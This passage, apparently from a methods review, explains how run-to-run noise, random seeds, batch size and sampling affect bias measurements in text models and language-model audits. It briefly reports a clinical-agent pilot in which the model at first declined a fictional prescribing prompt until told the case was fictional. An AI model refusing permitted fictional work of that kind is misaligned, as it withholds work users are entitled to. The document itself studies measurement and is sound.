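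|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested only texts of 512 tokens would conclude that batch size has no effect on this model. The pattern comes from one model and one type of graphics processor, and the researchers warn against relying on it elsewhere. But it makes a published rate of changed answers hard to interpret without the text length and batch size.

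Changing the batch size seldom changes which token the model chooses. When the researchers compared batch sizes 1 and 32 over 32,640 tokens, the choice changed 320 times in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 times in float16, which keeps more significant digits, and never in 32-bit precision. But longer answers are more likely to differ somewhere. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a version of the model gave answers averaging about 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed between the two batch sizes. A bias test that asks for a single letter gives the model far fewer chances to diverge than one that asks for a paragraph.

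The wording of an answer can change without changing the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed the software that computes attention, one part of the model's calculation, while keeping the model and prompts the same. The text of 55.1% of answers to mathematics problems changed, but accuracy was 90.2% with one version and 92.6% with the other. Repeating the run with the same software changed fewer than 1% of answers. Verma also found that effects of batch size can be hard to repeat. One answer from a Qwen model changed at batch size 8 but not at 32 or 128, and it did not change at any size in a later series of five repetitions.

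A test for this effect should begin by running the prompts twice in identical batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this in every experiment and found no changed tokens, which let them attribute later changes to batching. The team can then run prompts of realistic length, each alone and at the intended batch size, and count how many decisions change for each group. If batch-invariant kernels or 32-bit precision make the changes disappear, rounding was the cause.

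Only people who run the model themselves can choose the batch size. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, that companies offering models over the internet do not guarantee identical answers even at temperature zero. Auditors of those models therefore have to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary.

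## Choosing the number of runs and testing a mitigation method

A mitigation method can appear to reduce bias in a single comparison even if it increases bias on average. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, found this with gradient reversal, which trains a network to hide group membership in its internal representations. They measured bias amplification, the extent to which a model's predictions exaggerate an existing imbalance between groups in the data. In one pair of runs, bias amplification was 7.8% without the method and 6.1% with it. Over 16 runs of each, the average rose from 7.4% to 8.7%. The p-value was 0.0011, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the increase.

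The run that scored 6.1% was unusually favourable, at two standard deviations below the average score with the method. The standard deviation was 1.3 percentage points, and baseline scores varied less. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, comparing one randomly chosen run with the method to one randomly chosen baseline run would put the two in the wrong order between one time in six and one time in four.

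Qian and colleagues tested 22 mitigation methods and five baselines without mitigation. They trained each 16 times, which took 7,117 hours, and computed seven bias scores. In 14 of the 154 comparisons between a method and its baseline (9.1%), the method made the average score worse, yet at least one pair of runs showed an improvement. This percentage is the share of comparisons in which a misleading pair existed, not the probability of picking one.

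Across 16 runs of one method, the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. This difference of 12.6 percentage points was the largest variation. Most methods varied much less. For a score based on the ratio of those rates, 14 of the 27 methods and baselines had a range of less than 2 points. Even a small range can matter near a threshold. Another method scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in the next, on either side of a 20% threshold that has figured in a US legal case.

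Mitigation lowered the average bias score in 103 of the 154 comparisons, but in 36 of those it also made the score vary more from run to run, and in 54 it reduced accuracy. Greater variability matters to a developer who trains and deploys a single model, because that model may be much worse than the average.

All five tasks were image classification, and in the gradient reversal example the "groups" were colour and greyscale pictures. The study is good evidence that one run can mislead, but estimating the size of the effect in text requires studies of text models, such as that of Baldini and colleagues, in which varying the seed changed one toxicity model's equalized odds difference by 0.19.

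Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on the fairness of deep learning systems from major conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found that only 11 (34.4%) had used multiple identical runs.

### Why the same seed can give a different model

All 16 runs of each method used the same random seed, and therefore the same starting weights and data order. The runs still differed because a seed fixes only the random numbers a program draws, not how the computer carries out the arithmetic (Krishnamachari, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026).

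There are two main causes. First, software libraries often contain several kernels for the same operation and choose the fastest one when the run starts, so the choice can differ between runs. Second, some training operations add partial results in whatever order the processor's cores finish. Core timing matters in these operations, although it is usually not why a chat model's answers vary, as the previous section explained. Both causes can change how results are rounded, which alters the last digits of the weights. Over thousands of steps, the difference can grow until some predictions change.

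PyTorch and similar libraries have a deterministic mode that avoids nondeterministic operations. When Qian and colleagues wrote their paper, 25 common PyTorch functions had no deterministic version, and the mode added about 18% to the training time of one of their baselines. Even where the mode works, it only makes a run repeatable and doesn't show how results vary across runs. A team could get 6.1% every time when the average over other runs is 8.7%.

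Because the seed was fixed, the 16 runs show only that gradient reversal raised bias amplification on average for one data order and one set of starting weights. Both averages might have been different with another seed. A team that wants to know how a method usually performs should also vary the seed.

### What more runs can reduce

Each bias score contains both variation from the training run and sampling error from the test set. More runs average out the variation between runs but do little to reduce the sampling error, because the team tests every model on the same comments.

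Let s be the standard deviation of the score between runs, n the number of runs, and t the sampling error that all the runs share. Then, roughly:

standard error of the average score = √( s²/n + t² )

In the earlier example with 200 harmless comments about one group and 2,000 about the other, the sampling error of the gap was 2.2 percentage points. The table uses an assumed s of 3 points and treats all of the sampling error as shared between runs, which slightly overstates t.

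| Runs | 200 and 2,000 comments | 800 and 8,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

With the smaller test set, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 50 reduces the error by only 0.2 points. Collecting four times as many comments while keeping 10 runs reduces it by almost 1 point.

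*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* separated the two errors for a language model that transcribes speech. It measured accent bias as the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. When the researchers enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. The interval shrank so much partly because one accent group had only 51 recordings in the original set, while every group had 1,500 in the new one.

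Which error is larger depends on the task and the score. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks, two of them text tasks with BERT. They changed one source of variation at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data changed overall performance most. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the data order produced about as much as changing the starting weights. The balance can differ for group gaps, since the transcription model's results for Black speakers varied more between seeds than expected from the bootstrap interval. A team therefore has to measure both errors for its own score.

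If a team tests five models on 10,000 comments each, it has 50,000 predictions but only five training runs. Treating the predictions as independent evidence about the method would make the uncertainty look far too small. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, likewise cautions that its 200 test questions do not amount to 200 training seeds. The usual solution is to compute one bias score per run and compare those scores.

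### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains a baseline model n times and a mitigated model n times, using a different seed for each run. Let d be the smallest difference in average bias score that the team wants to detect. If the scores of both models have standard deviation s across runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of about 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84, or 2.8 standard errors in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

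n = 15.7 × s² / d²

The table shows the number of runs per method, rounded up.

| Difference to detect (d) | s = 0.02 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63 | 393 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 99 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 16 |

Testing a claimed reduction of 0.03 in the equalized odds difference therefore takes about 7 runs per method if s is 0.02, and about 44 if s is 0.05. Both values of s are realistic, since Roh and colleagues' results for neural networks had standard deviations between 0.016 and 0.053, although those networks classified photographs. If the formula gives fewer than about ten runs, it is sensible to add one or two, because the formula assumes that s is known, while a t-test uses an estimate of it.

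If each method is run only once, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of s√2, so it must exceed 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s, to stand out from the variation between seeds. This threshold is 0.06 when s is 0.02 and 0.14 when s is 0.05. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* applied this rule to the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate, and found that two systems with one run each had to differ by more than 0.30. For the accent score, detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94 runs per system, which the paper describes as more than anyone will train. Its estimates of s are rough because they came from only six runs.

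The estimate of s is the least reliable part of the calculation, and small pilot studies tend to underestimate it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. After an unlucky pilot of five runs, a team would plan 7 runs when it needed 17. Suppose a team estimates s as 0.05 from five runs and calculates that it needs 44. If the scores are bell-shaped, the 95% interval for s means that the team could need anywhere from 16 to 360 runs. The same estimate from 20 pilot runs would narrow that range to between 25 and 93. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests.

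They also give an example of how few runs can mislead, in which two sets of five runs from the same algorithm differed with a p-value of 0.031, which would normally count as significant. Such false alarms should occur in 5% of comparisons. In their data, with five runs per set, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, produced slightly more than that, and the bootstrap produced about twice as many. Welch's test suits mitigation methods well because they often change the spread along with the average.

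### Deciding what to compare

More runs protect against luck only if the team chooses its comparison in advance. With 154 tests at the 5% level, about eight would be significant even if no method had any effect. In the image study, 15 of the 22 methods made at least one of the seven bias scores worse, although many of those 15 improved the score they were designed for. A team that chose its score after seeing the results could therefore make most of these methods look good or bad.

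Krishnamachari recommends naming one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the others regardless of their results. If a team needs several tests, it can apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, for example, divided its tests into seven families and applied such a correction within each family.

Noise inflates absolute gaps, so a method that only makes training more stable will lower the average absolute gap without changing how the groups fare on average. Averaging signed gaps avoids this but can hide unfairness in individual models. If half the runs favour group A by 5 points and half favour group B by 5, the signed average is zero although every model is unfair to one group. A team can save the signed gap for each run and report the average, which shows whether the method tends to favour one group, and the spread, which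 shows how unfair an individual model is likely to be.

In many papers, researchers also claim that a method reduces bias "without loss of accuracy" because the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. With few runs, even a substantial drop may not be significant. Krishnamachari describes a better test, in which the team decides beforehand how large a loss it would accept, such as 1 percentage point, and then checks whether the confidence interval for the change excludes any larger loss. An interval from −0.4 to +0.3 points would support the claim, while one from −3 to +2 would not, even though both include zero.

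### When pairing runs by seed helps

A team can sometimes use fewer runs by training the baseline and the mitigated model with the same seeds. For each seed, it subtracts one model's bias score from the other's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. If a seed tends to raise the score of both models, the subtraction removes that shared effect.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. If both methods have the same standard deviation s, then

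variance of the average difference = 2s²(1 − ρ) / n

pairs of runs needed = 15.7 × s²(1 − ρ) / d²

For s = 0.05 and d = 0.03, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of pairs needed, from 44 to 22. At 0.9 the formula gives 5, though a few more would be prudent. At zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and a paired test is slightly weaker than an unpaired one because it has fewer independent values for estimating the spread. With a negative correlation, pairing increases the number needed, to 57 pairs at −0.3.

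Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs of a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. In one comparison over 22 seeds, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but from −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairs, so the reduction was statistically significant only in the paired analysis. Sharma did not test language models, and correlations for a text classifier may not be as high.

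Using the same seed number for both models may create no correlation, because, as Krishnamachari points out, two programs can use random numbers in a different order. If a mitigation method adds a layer to the network, for example, the program draws extra numbers for that layer's starting weights. This shifts every later draw, so the two models train on the comments in unrelated orders. The team can prevent this by using separate generators for the starting weights, data order and dropout, or by saving the data order to a file and loading it for both models.

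A shared data order could be particularly useful, since Ganesh and colleagues found that networks trained in the same order had nearly the same rises and falls in bias. But their networks all used the same training method, so the pattern may not hold when one network uses a mitigation method. Some methods cannot share the order. FairBatch, for example, works by changing which examples enter each mini-batch.

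Pairing is most natural when a method modifies a finished model, for instance by adjusting its thresholds or training it a little further, because each mitigated model can be compared with the original. For other methods, the team can estimate ρ in the pilot and use it to decide, before the main experiment, whether to pair runs.

A paired permutation test, such as the one in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level. The test calculates how often the average difference would be at least as large, in either direction, if the sign of each seed's difference were random. Five seeds allow 32 combinations of signs. Even if the method lowers bias for all five, two of the 32 combinations are at least as extreme, so the p-value is 0.0625.

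### The Multi-Bootstrap

Comparing one score per run accounts for the variation between runs but not for the sampling error in the test set. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for both. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with the full set of 25 BERT models, five of which Tang and Jiang used.

The procedure starts from a table of predictions, with one row per test item and one column per training run. A paired comparison uses two such tables, one for the baseline and one for the mitigated models.

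1. Draw as many runs as there are in the table, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw as many test items as there are in the test set, also with replacement.
3. Using the same drawn runs and items for both methods, compute the score for each run, average over runs, and subtract the baseline's average from the mitigated one.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.

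The spread of the 1,000 differences shows the combined uncertainty. The p-value for the test of whether bias fell is the share of repetitions in which it did not fall. If the runs of the two methods have no natural pairs, the program draws runs separately for each method but uses the same test items for both. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the program first averages their results so that they don't count as additional pretraining runs.

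Sellam and colleagues used the method to test counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she" in the training text to weaken the link between gender and occupation. They trained a small classifier on top of each BERT model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on template sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and the real share of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A higher correlation means the classifier follows the stereotypes more closely.

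The untreated models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. In a separate check, the researchers trained 25 classifiers on each of two untreated models. The average scores were 0.368 and 0.571, a difference of 0.203 with a p-value of 0.009. Anyone who labeled the first model "mitigated" would have found a large and statistically significant reduction in bias, although neither model had been treated. Training 25 classifiers per model could not have prevented this mistake, because each model's classifiers all shared a single pretraining run.

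The first experiment continued the pretraining of each of the 25 models for 50,000 steps on the altered text. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001, while accuracy barely changed. In this paired comparison, bias fell for most seeds. The reduction of 0.162 is smaller than the difference between the two untreated models, so comparing one untreated model with one unrelated treated model could easily have shown no reduction, or even an increase.

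In the second experiment, the researchers pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, for two million steps each, to test whether this would reduce bias more than the short continuation had. The new models' score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the continued models in this analysis, but the p-value was 0.132. The researchers then repeated the test with only one source of uncertainty at a time.

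| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who considered only the variation between seeds would have reported a clear additional benefit. The 25 runs provide good evidence that full pretraining gives a lower score on these 60 occupations, but the result might not hold for 60 others. Checking that would require testing more occupations, since training more models would hardly help. The new models also had fewer hidden words per training sequence (20 instead of 80), so even a significant difference would not have been due to the altered text alone.

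The Multi-Bootstrap has limits when there are few runs. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs, and Krishnamachari warns that intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight, because so few runs cannot represent the full range of outcomes. The method's proof also covers only scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other scores, but it is poorly suited to absolute gaps close to zero. Lum and colleagues showed that redrawing the test data inflates such scores further. Applying the method to signed gaps avoids that problem.

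### Safe and risky uses of seeds

Researchers use random seeds for several purposes, and a practice that suits one can mislead in another. The opinion piece *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) sorts these uses into safe and risky, then classifies 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research.

| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model on validation data | Safe | 12 |
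| Combining models trained with different seeds | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring how much results depend on the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Using one fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by changing only the seed | Risky | 24 |

The 48 risky papers are more than half of the total. The search covered only papers that contain the phrase "random seed", so it missed those that used one seed without mentioning it. Bethard therefore considers the count conservative.

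One problem with using a single fixed seed is that it does not guarantee the same result, as the image study confirmed. Bethard adds that a team that never tries other seeds will underestimate what its model can achieve. The more serious problem for bias is that researchers cannot tell from one seed how much the score varies.

In the last row of the table, Bethard argues that the seed is only one of many settings. A different learning rate or number of epochs might change which method comes out ahead, and a comparison that varies only the seed cannot show this. The criticism is fair for broad claims, but repeated runs with different seeds, as recommended in this section, are enough to test a claim that a method reduces bias with the stated settings. To support a claim that the method is better in general, the team also needs to vary the other settings and tune the baseline as much as the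 mitigation method. Otherwise the comparison may partly measure the effect of tuning, which Schelter and colleagues found could itself make fairness scores less variable.

A developer who needs one good model can train ten with different seeds, choose the best on validation data, and test it on new data. Qian and colleagues suggest a similar approach for finding a fairer model, although Amir and colleagues' clinical experiments suggest that the gain may be small. It is misleading, however, to choose a seed by its test score and then present that score as typical of the method.

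Suppose a mitigation method has no effect. A team trains five models with it, keeps the one with the lowest bias score on the test set, and compares it with a single baseline run. All six scores come from the same distribution, so the baseline has a one-in-six chance of being the lowest, and the method will appear to work five times out of six.

The size of the false improvement depends on the number of seeds and on s. The table shows how far the best score falls below the average, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

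| Seeds tried | s = 0.02 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.093 |

With the smaller standard deviation, reporting only the best of ten seeds is enough to produce an apparent reduction of 0.03, a difference that takes seven runs per method to detect by averaging. Readers cannot tell from the final score how many seeds a team tried, so the paper has to state the number and give the result for every seed.

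Dropping failed runs can have the same effect. Some runs crash or never learn the task, and there may be good reasons to leave them out of the average. But if a mitigation method makes one run in ten fail, the average of the other nine doesn't reflect that drawback. Krishnamachari advises writing the exclusion rule before seeing any results, never excluding a run because of the score under study, and reporting how many runs were lost. If the exclusions change the result noticeably, the team can publish it with and without the excluded runs.

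### When many runs cost too much

Few teams have the computing resources for 44 training runs. Pretraining one of the MultiBERTs took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the models are small by current standards. For a large language model, even two pretraining runs may be infeasible.

Applying a mitigation method often takes less compute than pretraining. The 25 continued runs in the MultiBERTs experiment took 50,000 steps each, or 1.25 million in total, fewer than the two million needed to pretrain a single model. These runs also produced the clearest result in the study. Other researchers can download the 25 original models and test their own methods on them without repeating the pretraining. Methods that only adjust a finished model's scores need even less compute.

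Teams can also get more information from the same number of runs. Ideally, a fair comparison would tune all of a model's settings afresh for every run, but this multiplies the computation required. Bouthillier and colleagues came close to this ideal with 51 times less computation by tuning the settings once, then randomising as many other things as possible in each run, including the starting weights, the data order and the split between training and test data.

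Giving each run its own data split makes the average more reliable. Runs that share one split also share whatever is unusual about it, and averaging cannot remove that. With separate splits, these accidents tend to cancel. A team can still pair runs by using a new split and data order for each pair and keeping both the same within the pair. The saving applies to estimates of overall performance, and nobody seems to have measured it for group gaps. When groups are small, the splits should preserve each group's share of each label.

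Even a few runs are useful if the paper is clear about their limits. Rearranging the sample-size formula gives the smallest difference that n runs per method can reliably detect:

d = s × √(15.7 / n)

With five runs and s = 0.02, this is 0.035. A team that found no significant effect could say that it would probably have detected a reduction of 0.035 but could have missed one of 0.02. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used only three seeds for each model and dataset. Some seeds gave almost no cognitive bias on a given test and others gave much more, but averaging over the three still recovered the original models' general pattern. Three runs are too few to support a claim about a small reduction, but they can show that a score is unstable. For small networks with long training, saved epochs may give a rough first estimate of s with almost no extra computation.

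The last option is to make a narrower claim. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a particular model from the procedure that produced it. A company deploying a single trained model needs to know how that model behaves, not how other seeds would have turned out, so it can spend its budget on a larger test set instead of more runs. But if the company retrains the model, even with the same data and settings, it has to measure the bias again.

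## Repeating measurements when a language model is audited through prompts

Many audits of large language models involve no training. The auditor compares a finished model's answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Every auditor measures the same weights, so the training seed does not matter, but the answers can still change from one measurement to the next.

Repeated audits of a language model can give different results, most obviously because of sampling. At its usual settings, a model draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same patient description can lead to "admit" in one run and "discharge" in the next. Some software lets the auditor fix these draws with a sampling seed, but not every interface to a hosted model does. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt and on server settings such as temperature and numerical precision. A provider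 can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so scores from March and June may describe different models.

These changes affect decisions as well as phrasing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with five sampling seeds each. The study found that 5–12% of the refusal decisions changed even at temperature zero, partly because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

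### How often identical prompts give different decisions

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this kind of variation in a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of linked decisions about a patient. In each of sixteen fictional cases, the model judged the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. The researchers scored six yes/no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid.

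They ran every case ten times without changing anything, including the one-line description of the patient's race, sex, age, insurance and level of English. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If the model admits a patient in three of the ten runs, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. The noise floor, which the paper calls the instability floor, is this share averaged over all cases and decisions. For the main model it was 8.7%.

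The floor varied widely around that average. It was 2.2% for intensive care but 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that decision, so the model may have been answering an unclear question in different ways. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs. In the other 21, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on average. An audit with a larger share of borderline cases will therefore have a higher floor. An earlier version of the experiment, with only four cases, had a floor of 13.6%.

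The researchers then repeated the experiment with five more models, so that the six came from five vendors.

| Model | Where it ran | Noise floor | 95% interval | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Locally | 2.5% | 0.4–5.5% | Caution with controlled drugs |
| Claude Sonnet | Hosted | 6.7% | 3.7–9.6% | Caution with controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | Hosted | 8.7% | 5.6–11.7% | Caution with controlled drugs |
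| Mistral 7B | Locally | 9.5% | 6.8–12.6% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locally | 21.5% | 18.1–24.8% | High urgency |
| Phi-3 mini | Locally | 23.7% | 19.4–28.4% | Referral |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini are the two smallest models of known size, yet they have the lowest and highest floors. Neither the vendor nor where the model ran predicted the floor any better. The six models ran at their default settings, which were not all the same, so the settings may explain some of the differences. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor on the system under test instead of using another model's.

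In a small pilot, changing the reference patient's description to that of a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the reference description unchanged altered 5 of 24, so the 6 changes could not by themselves be taken as evidence of bias. The researchers later found that some of the comparisons were also between differently worded prompts. The model had at first declined the prescribing prompt for the reference patient, and they had sent it again with an explanation that the case was fictional.

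### Why a real difference barely changes the flip rate

The natural next step is to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this works badly for yes/no decisions. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p when the prompt mentions group A and with probability q when it mentions group B, and each run is independent. Two runs for the same group disagree if one gives "yes" and the other "no", which can happen in two ways:

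Floor for A = 2p(1 − p)

Floor for B = 2q(1 − q)

The flip rate compares one run for A with one run for B:

Flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so

Flip rate = average floor + (p − q)²

The difference between the groups adds only its square to the flip rate, so a difference of ten percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01, or one percentage point.

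| "Yes" for A | "Yes" for B | Floor for A | Average floor | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 48% | 45% | 46% |

In the second row, the model answers "yes" ten percentage points more often for group B, but the flip rate is 50%, against an average floor of 49%. Even an auditor who knew the floor exactly would need almost 20,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise at the 5% significance level.

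The table also shows why the auditor has to measure the floor for both groups. In the third row, the groups differ by 30 points, yet the flip rate equals the floor for A. In the last row, the flip rate is lower than the floor for A, so an auditor who repeated only A's prompts might conclude that changing the group made the model more consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor only for the reference patient, so they draw no conclusions about bias from their own flip rates.

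### Counting the direction of each flip

A flip rate ignores whether the answer changed from "no" to "yes" or from "yes" to "no". Keeping that information makes the same difference much easier to detect. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the possible results for one case are:

"Yes" for A, "no" for B: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

"No" for A, "yes" for B: 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

In 400 cases, about 200 answers would flip, 120 in favour of "yes" for B and 80 in favour of "yes" for A. If the group had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two answers differ and checks whether they lean in one direction. It needs only one run per group for each case and no estimate of the noise floor. With about 400 cases, it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while the flip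 rate needed almost 20,000 cases for the same chance.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the test using probabilities based on their main model, whose answers were steadier than in this example. When the "yes" probability rose by ten percentage points in every case, the test detected the change in 15% of simulations with 50 cases, 44% with 100, and 94% with 300. It almost never detected the change with the 16 cases of the original experiment.

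The signed test can miss effects that cancel out. In another set of simulations, the probability rose by ten points in half the cases and fell by ten in the other half. Even with 300 cases, the test gave a significant result in at most 5% of simulations, about what chance alone would produce. This pattern could occur in practice if, for instance, a model admitted more women than men with one condition and fewer with another. To find it, the auditor has to repeat each case many times for each group, or test separate sets of cases chosen in advance. Extra calls are therefore best used for new cases when the question is about the overall direction, and for repetitions when it is about individual cases.

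### What majority voting and temperature zero change

Auditors can reduce sampling noise by running each prompt several times and keeping the most common answer. For the main clinical model, a majority vote over three runs lowered the floor from 8.7% to 6.3%, and a vote over five lowered it to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (interval 18% to 64%). Among the four local models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

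Voting removes so little because it works best where the model is already fairly consistent. If the probability of "yes" is 10%, a vote over five runs reduces the floor for that decision from 18% to 1.7%. If the probability is 50%, the floor stays at 50% for any odd number of votes.

Voting also changes the size of the difference between groups. With five votes, probabilities of 50% and 60% become 50% and 68%, while 10% and 20% become 1% and 6%. A 10-point gap grows to 18 points in the first case and shrinks to 5 in the second. These figures are correct for a product that takes a vote before it acts, but not for one that asks the model once.

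Setting the temperature to zero had a stronger effect. Three of the four local models gave the same decisions in all five repetitions, and the floor for Phi-3 mini fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. The floor for gpt-oss-20b, a separate hosted model, was 10% at temperature one and about 2% at temperature zero. The remaining variation may come from the batch-size effects described earlier. The service also returned 48 different system fingerprints in 400 calls. These fingerprints are codes that identify the server's configuration.

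Temperature zero lowers the floor but does not suit every audit. For a simple yes/no choice, the model always gives the likelier answer at temperature zero. Raising the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% therefore flips every answer, while raising it from 10% to 40% flips none. If customers use the model at its default temperature, the audit should use that temperature too.

### A procedure for reporting flip rates

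Bellibatlu and colleagues turn these results into four steps:

1. Run each group's prompts several times on the same cases, in a random order that mixes the groups, and record the time of each run. Change nothing between repetitions.
2. Report the noise floor separately for each decision, because one average can hide large differences.
3. Show each flip rate beside the floors for both groups, and test the direction with a signed paired test. Treat a flip rate within the floor as uninformative, not as evidence of fairness.
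4. State the temperature and other settings, and use those of the deployed system.

Mixing the groups in the first step keeps a change on the server from being mistaken for a difference between the groups. If an auditor ran all of group A's prompts on Monday and all of group B's on Tuesday, an overnight update would affect only group B's results. Hosted models can change without notice, so the researchers also advise measuring the floor again whenever the model may have been updated.

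Ten runs of the sixteen cases took 800 calls to the model, which is a moderate number, but measuring the noise floor for every group multiplies it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* takes a similar approach. It compares each patient with a White man in the same case and with the same sampling seed, and it reports the noise floor and the smallest effect it could have detected. Sharing a seed can reduce noise in the same way as pairing training runs, although the benefit probably fades once the two answers start to differ.

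### Comparing six groups with two runs

A different mistake can occur when an audit covers more than two groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on fictional job applications, loan applications and medical cases. They gave each profile six names, chosen to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and collected 7,909 decisions.

An early draft compared the range of scores across the six names (highest minus lowest) with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft described as substantial bias. But six random scores usually have a wider range than two. For normally distributed noise, the ratio of the expected ranges is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. The ratio is 1.5 for three scores and 2.7 for ten.

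The remedy is to compare the range across six groups with the range expected from six repeated runs. Under the original comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style had more variation between names than between runs. Under the corrected comparison, only ten did, and those ten passed mostly because the model had given nearly the same score every time, which put the noise floor close to zero.

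The team also tested whether the same group tended to score lower across profiles. This test, the counterpart of the signed test for two groups, can detect a small, consistent difference even when the range is no wider than noise. Four of 34 combinations, all in hiring, showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In each, White men's names had the lowest average, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

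The pattern appeared again in twelve profiles that the team added later. The paper reports a p-value of 0.028, the probability that White men's names would come last in both sets by chance. That calculation is appropriate if the team predicted in advance which group would come last. The probability that the same group, whichever it was, would come last in both sets by chance is one in six, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

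Others can repeat the analysis exactly because the team released the individual decisions and the analysis code. They can't collect the same decisions again from the three hosted models, because the interface offered no control over temperature or the sampling seed and, for the later runs, recorded only the type of model, not its exact version. The fourth model, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, ran locally at temperature zero. The paper says that others can reproduce its output "bit for bit", but also reports that three identical requests to a local model at temperature zero led to two different decisions. A downloadable model is easier to identify and test again, but the auditor still has to check whether it gives the same answers.

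Analysis code can also drop repeated runs by mistake. In an earlier analysis, the difference between groups in how often the model asked for more information was close to statistical significance (p = 0.063), but the program had kept only the last run for each profile and name. A later analysis that included all the runs showed no sign of a difference.

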